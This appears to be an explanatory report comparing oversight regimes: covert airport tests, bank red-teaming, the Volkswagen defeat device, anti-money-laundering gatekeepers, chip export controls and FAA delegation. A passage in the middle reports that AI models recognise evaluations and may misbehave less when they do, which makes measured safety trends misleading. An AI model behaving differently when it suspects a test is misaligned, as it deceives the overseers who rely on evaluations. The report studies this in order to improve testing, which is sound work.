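### Undercover tests at airports

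Airport screeners get no notice of a covert test. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials briefed on a Homeland Security investigation. The inspector general, Roth, told the Senate that the official results were classified Secret, so the public never saw them.

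Later results were also poor. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, cite a source who put the failure rate in a new round of tests at more than half. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) confirms that its testers visited 20 airports and found failures of people, equipment and procedures. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, accepted all eight of the office's recommendations but had completed only one by June 2019.

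The fall from 96 percent to "more than half" may not mean that screening improved, because nobody outside government knows whether the two rounds used the same items or methods. The figures also do not mean that most people carrying weapons get through, because the testers were trying to beat the system, while many of the guns that screeners find belong to passengers who forgot they had them. The covert tests are, however, the better guide to how screening would perform against a determined attacker.

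Agencies can also test themselves badly. In 2016, GAO reported that the TSA had hired a contractor to check the reliability of its covert tests, and that the agency did not track whether airports acted on the resulting national recommendations. By 2019, two TSA offices were running covert tests. According to Defense Daily, GAO found that one office chose its tests by assessing risks and produced sound results, while the other relied on professional judgement and could not ensure the quality of its results.

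### Hired hackers in banks

Financial regulators have gone furthest in making attack tests resemble real attacks. The Bank of England launched a scheme called CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both, a bank hires specialists to study the criminals and states likely to attack it, and then hires hackers to imitate their attacks on its live systems. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the staff who defend the network do not.

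The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for financial institutions that the authorities select, normally at least every three years. An outside intelligence provider proposes scenarios, the control team chooses at least three, and the authority must approve the work before the attack begins. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can help them, for example by giving them a working password, so that the test also covers what happens after an intruder gets in. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together.

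| Programme | Who chooses the scenario | What defenders know beforehand | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC-run exercises in 2025 | NRC inspectors | The date, but not the scenario | The NRC, the owner and Congress; the public sees totals |
| Owner-run exercises after 2028 | The owner, with the NRC choosing the target, according to Groom | Depends on the owner's precautions | The NRC and the owner, with no formal outcome |
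| Airport covert tests | Government testers | Nothing | Government and Congress, mostly in classified reports |
| Bank tests under DORA | The bank's control team, from an outside firm's proposals, with official approval | Nothing | The bank and its authority |

Banks have considerable influence over these tests because they choose and pay the testers. The largest banks must use outside hackers, while others may use their own staff for some tests if the authority agrees. Regulators limit the conflict of interest by supervising the test from the start and reviewing the bank's repair plan. They keep the findings confidential. At the end, the authority attests that the test followed the rules, but not that the bank is secure. Other EU authorities can accept this attestation.

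### When the subject recognises the test

Keeping a test secret from the guards does not help if the thing being tested can detect the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that broke US pollution limits, using software that recognised the official test. For the test, a car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds. The software monitored signs such as the car's speed over time and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

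Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. They worked for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that wanted to show that diesels could be clean. In their 2014 results, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly complied. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after officials threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

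US regulators then told manufacturers to expect additional tests under other driving conditions, without saying which. The EU began requiring road tests for new car models in September 2017, at first allowing emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. A manufacturer can still try to detect a road test, but road tests cover much more of a car's normal use than laboratory tests do.

AI models can recognise tests too. In late 2026, developers reported in system cards, which they publish with new models, that some models showed more signs than their predecessors of recognising that they were being evaluated. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. A model trained on a lot of text about AI testing can learn what a test looks like without anyone installing a defeat device.

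A model may recognise that it is being tested without behaving better as a result. Researchers can check whether recognition affects behaviour by changing the model's internal activity. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising an evaluation, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that recognition had improved some of its scores, though such interventions can also have other effects on the model.

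Even a modest effect can make a trend misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it believes are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

$$0.5\times 5\%=2.5\%.$$

If its successor recognises 90 percent of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5 percent. The new model looks five times safer even though it behaves just as badly in use.

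Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work, and can monitor models after release. Monitoring is the closest equivalent to putting instruments in a car, and it works best for common kinds of misbehaviour but is much less useful for rare and dangerous ones. Engineers could safely let a Volkswagen pollute for a few hundred miles to measure its exhaust, but nobody can responsibly give a model a real chance to help build a weapon. So tests for the worst behaviour have to be staged, and those may be the easiest for a capable model to distinguish from real use.

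### From "passed" to "withstands"

Passing a test shows that a defence stopped particular people using particular methods on a particular day. Concluding that it would stop a real adversary requires several further assumptions.

One assumption is that the testers were at least as skilled as the adversary. Plant managers with rubber guns were less skilled, and even an expert team can miss an attack that someone else finds later, as happened with the cipher candidate SIKE. Another assumption is that notice made no difference. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear inSecurity* points out that the NRC told one owner the date and time of an exercise more than a month ahead. Some notice is unavoidable when people with simulated weapons are going to enter a nuclear plant, but the exercise then measures how a prepared guard force performs.

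The scope of the test also matters. A bank that stops a test attack on its payment system may still be vulnerable through a supplier the test left out. Testers usually have to obey the law and avoid real damage, so they cannot bribe or threaten employees as an adversary could.

Repetition is the easiest assumption to put into numbers. If a guard force would lose a share $q$ of realistic attacks, its chance of winning $n$ independent exercises in a row is

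$$(1-q)^n.$$

A force that would lose three attacks in ten has a 49 percent chance of winning two exercises in a row. Showing with about 95 percent confidence that a force would lose fewer than one attack in ten requires 29 straight wins. At one exercise every three years, that would take more than 80 years. Pooling results from many plants gives a better estimate of their average performance, but an attacker can look for the weakest plant.

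AI developers can repeat a test thousands of times at little cost, but this solves the problem only if the repetitions differ in ways that matter. If a model can recognise a test by its format, it can recognise every repetition that uses the same format.

A failed exercise supports conclusions with fewer assumptions than a successful one. If a plant has months to prepare and still loses to poorly trained attackers, better attackers arriving without warning would probably win too, unless the exercise was unrealistic. The 27 failures of the 1990s are therefore stronger evidence of weakness than the 30 effective exercises of 2025 are of strength. The 2025 results do suggest improvement, because the NRC had by then introduced better-trained attackers and laser weapons.

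A passing result also goes out of date when the defence changes. Since November 2000, the NRC has barred owners from adding guards or barriers just for an exercise, and the Energy Department requires its own sites to keep any improvements they make for one. A developer that retrains a model or gives it new tools has to test it again, because the earlier result may no longer apply.

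## Duties on private gatekeepers, and penalties that deter

No agency has enough staff to examine every bank customer or every buyer of an AI chip, so governments rely on gatekeepers, private firms with a legal duty to check their own customers. The rules against money laundering (making criminal earnings look lawful) are the oldest large system of this kind. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) identifies the system's basic weakness: a bank often profits from the customers it is supposed to turn away.

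### A payment through a shell company

Suppose a fraudster has stolen $480,000. He registers a shell company (one that does no real business) as a furniture importer and pays an acquaintance to pose as its owner.

A US bank that opens an account for the company has to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it, and one person who controls it. The acquaintance shows a genuine passport and passes the check. The fraudster could also have given five people 20 percent each, keeping every stake below the threshold, just as people split a deposit to stay under a reporting limit. The bank would then have had to identify only the controller.

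The bank also asks what payments to expect, and the acquaintance says about $50,000 a month. In the third month, $480,000 arrives from a company abroad, and two days later $475,000 leaves for a third country. The bank's monitoring software flags the account because the sum is almost ten times the expected amount and nearly all of it left so quickly. An analyst finds no website and no payments for freight or storage. She asks for an invoice, and the acquaintance sends a plausible one.

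When a bank suspects a customer of fraud, it generally has 30 days to file a report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report and forbids it to tell the customer, who could otherwise empty the account and destroy records. Closing the account without explanation would probably alert the fraudster anyway, so investigators sometimes ask a bank to leave a suspicious account open.

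The $475,000 is abroad by the time the report arrives, so the report does not stop the payment. It does give an investigator a name, an address and the next account in the chain, which may be enough to build a case later.

### Too many reports

US institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. Much of this volume is unavoidable because criminal payments are rare. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is criminal, and the software flags 90 percent of criminal payments and 1 percent of innocent ones. Out of a million payments, it will flag 90 criminal and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred concerns a crime. Analysts discard many of the false alerts, but they have to decide quickly and with little information.

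Penalties push the number of reports up further. A regulator may fine a bank for failing to report a criminal, but hardly ever for reporting an innocent customer, so a cautious bank reports whenever it is in doubt. The economist Előd Takáts compared this to crying wolf. In his model, raising the fine beyond a certain point makes the reports less useful, because investigators can no longer tell which ones the banks took seriously.

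A bank can also protect itself by dropping the customer. Suppose a small money-transfer firm brings a bank $5,000 a year in fees, and the bank sees a one in 1,000 chance a year that the account will lead to a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10,000 a year, so the bank closes the account even though the firm is almost certainly honest. In 2013, Barclays said it would close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer firms, including one that many Somali families relied on for money from relatives abroad. The Global Anticorruption Blog reports that banks commonly cut ties with entire low-income countries for similar reasons, and that South Sudan has had trouble obtaining international finance. Judge and Kashyap (2024) note that the US rules can affect anyone's access to financial services, yet attract very little public or academic debate.

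In October 2025, US regulators told banks that a cash transaction close to the $10,000 reporting limit is not by itself a reason to file a suspicion report, and that they don't have to document every decision not to file. This should remove some of the least useful reports. In March, however, the Treasury had exempted all US-formed companies from a 2021 law that required them to report their real owners to FinCEN. Banks still have to ask a company who owns it, but investigators lost a register that would have covered companies like the fraudster's furniture importer.

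### Seizures and deterrence

Authorities recover very little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized about 0.2 percent of what criminals laundered through the financial system. Ronald Pol's 2020 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), put the figure at about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, or 0.1 percent. Pol estimated that compliance cost banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, a hundred times what authorities recovered.

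Both of Pol's figures are rough. In his abstract, reproduced in Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering*, he concedes that the data are poorly validated and the findings "cannot be definitive". Wired-Gov cites a lower estimate of the cost, just over $200 billion in 2023.

A more basic objection is that seizures do not measure deterrence, since rules that deterred everyone would produce no seizures. If the rules had halved laundering from $6 trillion to $3 trillion, authorities who seized $3 billion would still have recovered only 0.1 percent of what remained.

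This is a good reply to Pol, but it does not show that the rules deter anyone. If they did, launderers should find their work harder and charge more for it. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering had declined or become more difficult or expensive. Reuter called the results of the global effort "somewhere between disappointing and wretched", according to the University of Maryland's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*. One reason may be that many criminals do not need a bank. The Central Bank of The Bahamas' *Research Proceedings on the 6th Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime* (2025), which discusses the review, notes that drug dealers often receive cash and spend it on more drugs.

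According to the same proceedings, the evidence is too poor to support more than a tentative verdict either way. Comparing countries does not settle the question. Those that follow the rules closely tend to have less crime, but Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) point out that they are also richer and can afford more elaborate controls.

Nazzari and Reuter did find evidence that the system helps the police. In the United States, banks' reports often add details or corroboration to cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers. The case for gatekeepers in finance therefore rests mostly on the evidence they give investigators, and much less on the criminals they turn away.

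### When a violation does not pay

Whether a gatekeeper does its job depends partly on the consequences of not doing it. Game theorists study this choice with the inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the arms control problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

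In the simplest version, a firm that obeys gets nothing extra. A firm that breaks the rule gains $g$ if nobody catches it. If the inspector catches it, the firm loses the gain and pays a penalty $F$. With a chance $p$ of being caught, the violation brings on average

$$(1-p)g-pF.$$

The firm has no financial reason to break the rule when this is zero or less, which means

$$p\ge\frac{g}{g+F}.$$

Suppose a violation brings in $10 million, and a violator who is caught loses that gain and pays a $40 million penalty. A 20 percent chance of being caught is then enough to deter the violation. With a $1 million penalty, the chance has to be about 91 percent.

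The formula applies only if a violator who is caught gives up the gain. If the firm keeps the gain, the required chance of being caught rises to $g/F$. That chance is 25 percent for the $40 million penalty, while the $1 million penalty cannot deter the firm even if the inspector is certain to catch it. Confiscating the profit therefore matters as much as the size of the fine, especially when the fine is small.

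Many violations earn more the longer they last. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, analyse a case in which a full check at the end of the year always exposes a violation, and the inspector can make one extra visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. The best plan is to choose among these dates at random, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Whether the violator starts at once or just after the first or second date, detection then takes on average

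$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2+\tfrac{1}{6}\times 3=\tfrac{11}{6}\text{ quarters},$$

or five and a half months. If the violation brings in $1 million a month, a penalty above $5.5 million is enough to deter it, even if the firm keeps what it earned. Without the extra visit the penalty would have to exceed $12 million. The inspector can use the same three chances whatever the gain and the penalty are. This is useful because, as Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge, anyone outside the firm can often estimate these amounts only very roughly.

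Inspectors lose some of this advantage when the firm can count their visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer visits than there are periods. Suppose there are two periods and one visit, and the firm gains $10 million by breaking the rule but pays a $40 million penalty if caught. If the inspector comes in the first period, the firm can safely break the rule in the second. The inspector's best plan is to come in the first period only one time in six, and otherwise in the second. A firm that knows this plan breaks the rule only after a first-period visit. A chance of more than 20 percent of a second visit would deter it even then.

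### Fines on banks

TD Bank's US business pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. For six years, its automatic monitoring had excluded most of its transactions by value, while three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Prosecutors said managers had held the compliance budget flat as the bank grew.

The bank's main gain was probably the money it saved on compliance, because its fees from the three networks would have been small by comparison. Suppose it saved $100 million a year, or $600 million in all. A $3 billion penalty would outweigh this if the chance of being caught was at least

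$$\frac{600}{600+3{,}000}\approx 17\%.$$

By this calculation, the penalty was large enough to deter another bank that thinks regulators would catch it at least one time in six. Regulators also capped the size of TD's US retail business, which may cost the bank more than the fine.

Large fines have nevertheless not stopped violations. The Global Anticorruption Blog, summarising Nazzari and Reuter, reports that authorities have fined virtually every large US and West European bank over money laundering, that many of the violations involved the board of directors, and that the fines have barely affected share prices or have even raised them. A rise suggests that the owners can tolerate the penalties, although it may only mean that investors had feared worse.

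The formula also treats a bank as one person, but shareholders pay the fine while managers make the decisions. A manager who earns a bonus by cutting the compliance budget, and leaves before regulators notice, keeps the bonus and faces no penalty. Penalties on individuals, such as the loss of past bonuses or a ban from the industry, deter such managers directly.

### Fines on AI developers

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is probably enough for many of its duties. If a developer would save $50,000 by not publishing a required document, a 5 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter it, and anyone can check whether the document has been published. The fine is much too small when disclosure would lose the developer a lot of money. A developer that could close a $10 million contract by concealing a serious incident until the deal is done would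 be deterred only by a 91 percent chance of being caught, and concealed incidents are the violations regulators are least likely to find. The real penalty could be higher, because a developer can be fined for each violation and may lose customers in a scandal.

The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose AI models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in sales could pay €300 million, and deterring a violation worth €100 million to it would require a 25 percent chance of detection. For a start-up with €100 million in sales, the maximum is €15 million, and deterring a violation worth €10 million would require a 40 percent chance. A company that expects the regulator to impose only a tenth of the maximum will base its decision on that smaller fine.

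Penalties for illegal exports rise with the value of the sale. In February 2026, the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials received a $252 million penalty for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). If a seller's profit is 30 percent of the price, a penalty of twice the price makes illegal sales unprofitable once the chance of detection reaches about 13 percent. Raising that chance requires more staff, and the administration has asked Congress for enough posts to double the export-control workforce.

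No court can collect a fine from a foreign intelligence service, and a government that wants nuclear weapons may value them above anything other countries can threaten to take away. Sanctions, isolation or military action can replace $F$, but each government weighs them differently. Avenhaus and Krieger describe how IAEA administrators wanted to express deterrence as a single probability of detection, even though states have different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett objected that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". A government can, however, fine the companies that a foreign state has to buy from, which is a large part of the case for making chip suppliers gatekeepers.

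### Gatekeepers for AI chips

Three kinds of firm are in a position to check who gets large amounts of compute.

| Gatekeeper | What it can check | When it can refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Large orders and their stated users | Before the sale | Often sells through other firms |
| Server maker | The buyer, the payment and the delivery address | Before shipment | Sees little after delivery |
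| Cloud provider | The customer, the payment and the amount of computing used | At any time | The customer may be a front for someone else |

Chip sellers have two advantages over banks as gatekeepers. Their most dangerous customers place very large orders, which are much easier to examine one by one than millions of payments. Refusing a sale also keeps the chips from the buyer, whereas a bank usually files its report after the money has gone.

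Both advantages appear in a case that US prosecutors brought in March 2026 against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, who are presumed innocent. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that in October 2023 English ordered 750 servers from a Californian company for about $170 million, on behalf of a supposed buyer in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English allegedly signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and the following January paid more than $20 million towards the order.

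The order began to fail when the server company arranged a compliance review and English asked by email to include Zheng and Kelly in the discussion. The company replied that Zheng's firm was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the list. In February, the chip maker tried to confirm who would use the chips in Thailand but could not, and the sale fell through. In April, English tried to order another 500 servers from the same company for a second Thai buyer, and that sale also failed.

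A check of the paperwork alone would not have stopped the order, because English had signed everything the supplier asked for. In a group chat months earlier, Kelly had passed on a request for more details about the company, its customers and its revenue, and English had allegedly replied that he had faked them weeks before. The sale was stopped because an employee noticed who was missing from an email and a chip maker tried to find the buyer.

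The server company also told the conspirators exactly what had made it suspicious, and within three months they returned with a different buyer. A bank may question a customer, but it must keep any report secret. The Justice Department does not say how investigators learned of the scheme. Nvidia told Gerut that its checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, but did not say which prosecutions. A clear duty to report failed orders in confidence would help, because a refusal alone leaves the buyer free to try elsewhere. Even if each supplier independently turns away 90 percent of false buyers, a smuggler who tries 20 suppliers has an 88 percent chance of finding one that sells.

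Some smugglers get through. Gerut describes a case in which prosecutors say a property company in Tampa, Florida, was a front for sending 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia long maintained that smugglers were not diverting its most advanced chips to China. Many of the questions about diversion concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported about 50,000 more Nvidia processors than Nvidia could find. As late as November 2026, Nvidia said it had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" claims of diversion by Megaspeed, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections by US officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no violations.

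On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, but he confirmed that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes his explanation that during inspections "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

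Nvidia had some reason for suspicion before it sold to Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026) reports that the company passed Nvidia's check even though it had no revenue and its ownership was unclear. A US bank opening an account for such a company would at least have had to identify a person who controlled it. Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it, according to Bloomberg findings described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), but Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public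 charges as of 1 December.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". Much of US export law also depends on what the seller knew, which gives sellers a reason not to look too closely at their buyers. The law counts deliberate disregard of warning signs as knowledge, but prosecutors have to prove that the disregard was deliberate. A duty to verify a buyer's owners, income and data centre before any large sale would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could check whether the seller had complied without having to determine what anyone believed.

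An executive's undisclosed relationship with someone at a major customer is a conflict of interest, and banks and chip makers need compliance staff who can refuse a sale over an executive's objection. Huang told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling", but Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. It has also introduced software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

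That is true, and it is a reason for sharing information with the government, but it is a weaker excuse for missing what a company's own customer check should have found. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether such companies can be trusted "without perpetual oversight", and the history of bank fines suggests that they cannot.

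### Cloud providers

A cloud provider can keep checking after the sale, because the chips stay in its data centre. It can also recognise a large training run without reading the customer's data. Reaching the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations takes about 10,000 H100 chips for a month, and few customers rent that many. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report large training runs by them, but it had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. The licensing rule of November 2026 instead makes chip suppliers responsible for whom a data centre serves.

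Checks based on size don't stop a customer who needs only a few chips, or one who misuses a finished model through an ordinary account. In the second case, the developer that runs the model is the gatekeeper, and like a bank, it must find a few dangerous customers among millions of harmless ones. If regulators fine it only for the dangerous users it misses, it will also have a bank's incentive to drop honest customers who look risky, such as a biology laboratory in a poor country. A regulator can limit this by requiring the firm to offer refused customers a human review, and by counting wrongful refusals as well as missed threats when judging the firm's performance.

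## Who does the checking

Gatekeepers check their customers, but someone also has to check the gatekeepers and every other firm that a regime covers. A regulator can send its own inspectors, delegate the checking to the firm's own employees, or rely on a third-party audit, which an outside company carries out and the firm usually pays for.

| Arrangement | Who employs the checker | Main advantage | Main weakness |
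|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The firm | The checker knows the product best | The employer can punish an unwelcome finding |
| Third-party audit | An outside company | The auditor can specialise and compare firms | The auditor wants the firm's business next year |
| State inspection | The government | Inspectors can demand access by law | Inspectors are often too few or know too little |

Any of these arrangements can lead to capture, in which the checker comes to serve the firm instead of the public. Aircraft certification combines delegation with state inspection, and the Boeing 737 MAX case shows in unusual detail how both can fail.

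### How the FAA delegates

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft by issuing a type certificate and, as Airways explains, separately requires an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft before delivery. Manufacturers' employees have done part of this work for the government for decades. The FAA used to rely mainly on individual engineers it appointed itself. In 2005 it created a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole unit inside a company and the company manages the unit's members.

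FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA". Its members are supposed to decide as FAA engineers would, but Boeing pays their salaries. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50 staff. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that bringing all delegated work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

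### What the FAA did not know about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, needed readings from two kinds of sensor, and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. The new version relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

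This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance was also poorly suited to new technology in an existing aircraft model.

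Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a faulty MCAS activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's delegated employees knew about this test, but congressional investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. Business Jet Traveler describes another case from their inquiry, in which a delegated employee raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about repeated MCAS activation. Boeing did not adequately change the design in response, and the employee did not report the concerns to the FAA.

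Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training to require. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

Concealment was only part of the problem. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate. The final House report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, found a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the House Transportation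 Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can operate critical controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate certain approvals of critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve new members of a delegated unit, and the law forbids managers from interfering with their work.

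AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026) reports that the law's requirements significantly prolonged certification of the smallest MAX, which regulators did not approve until August 2026. Boeing also had to fix an engine anti-icing system that could overheat, so the law does not account for the whole delay.

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and nobody had recorded the removal. The FAA had issued every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself since 2019, so government inspectors had checked the finished aircraft, but by then an interior wall covered the place where the bolts should have been. When the FAA audited Boeing's production process after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of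 89 checks.

The FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month. It has since raised the limit to 47, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). In September 2025 it also proposed a fine for several violations. In one, a Boeing employee allegedly pressed a delegated employee to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver on time. The alleged pressure came more than two years after the ban on interference.

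Later that month, FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could again issue some airworthiness certificates, alternating weeks with the agency. After eight months of data, the FAA judged that Boeing's findings were comparable to its own. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has issued the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It had lost that right for the 787 in 2022 over production quality.

The alternating weeks were a sensible trial and good evidence that Boeing's staff can do the final check competently. They are weaker evidence of what the staff will do under pressure, because Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that its own authority depended on them. The FAA's better argument is that its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where someone could have seen the missing bolts.

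### The argument for delegation

The case for delegation has five premises:

1. The manufacturer's engineers understand the product better than government engineers do.
2. Using them is faster and cheaper than hiring enough government engineers.
3. They will apply the regulator's standard even when it costs their employer money.
4. They will tell the regulator what it needs to know.
5. The regulator keeps enough expertise to notice when they don't.

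If all five hold, delegation gives the public at least as much safety at a lower cost.

The first two premises are largely true of aviation. When a firm has reason to conceal something, the fourth fails, and usually the third as well. Suppose that a manufacturer's engineer would spot 95 percent of dangerous faults and a less familiar government engineer only 70 percent. If the manufacturer's engineer reports a share $s$ of the faults found, the regulator learns of $0.95s$ of them. Delegation then works better only if

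$$s>\frac{0.70}{0.95}\approx 74\%.$$

An engineer may report nearly every fault that takes an afternoon to fix but far fewer of those that would delay a delivery. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's delegated employees, 39 percent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

A regulator should therefore delegate routine work and keep the decisions where the firm has the most to lose from an honest answer. Which decisions those are can change. MCAS looked fairly minor in its first version, but Boeing later made it more dangerous. A regulator that delegates a decision needs to learn of any change that would have led it to keep the decision.

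The fifth premise protects the regulator when the others fail, but delegation can weaken that protection because the regulator's engineers become less familiar with detailed work they no longer do. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the inspector general found that, two years after the crashes, the FAA still lacked enough engineering resources and did not thoroughly oversee the Boeing staff to whom it delegated work.

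### Capture

A captured regulator has the information it needs and still decides in the firm's favour. This differs from being honest but badly informed, as the FAA partly was about MCAS. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight among the five main factors in the House report. In one case, FAA managers sided with Boeing against FAA specialists who wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables if an engine broke apart.

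Managers sometimes overrule specialists for good reasons, so such a decision does not prove capture. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether the reasons were good, so a regulator should record them. GAO had the same difficulty judging the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decision to remove weapons from its design basis threat.

*New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a report for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, examines protections against undue influence in UK regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions. It recommends that regulators have their own resources and statutory powers, and that other independent institutions be able to hold them to account. Regulators and independent bodies should also develop the tests, because firms that write their own tests can game them.

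They warn against giving a safety regulator a second duty to promote growth or innovation, which in the cases they studied could compromise safety without much public benefit. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, but the 737 MAX case suggests that removing such a duty is not enough, because a regulator can still come to see a manufacturer's schedule as its own problem.

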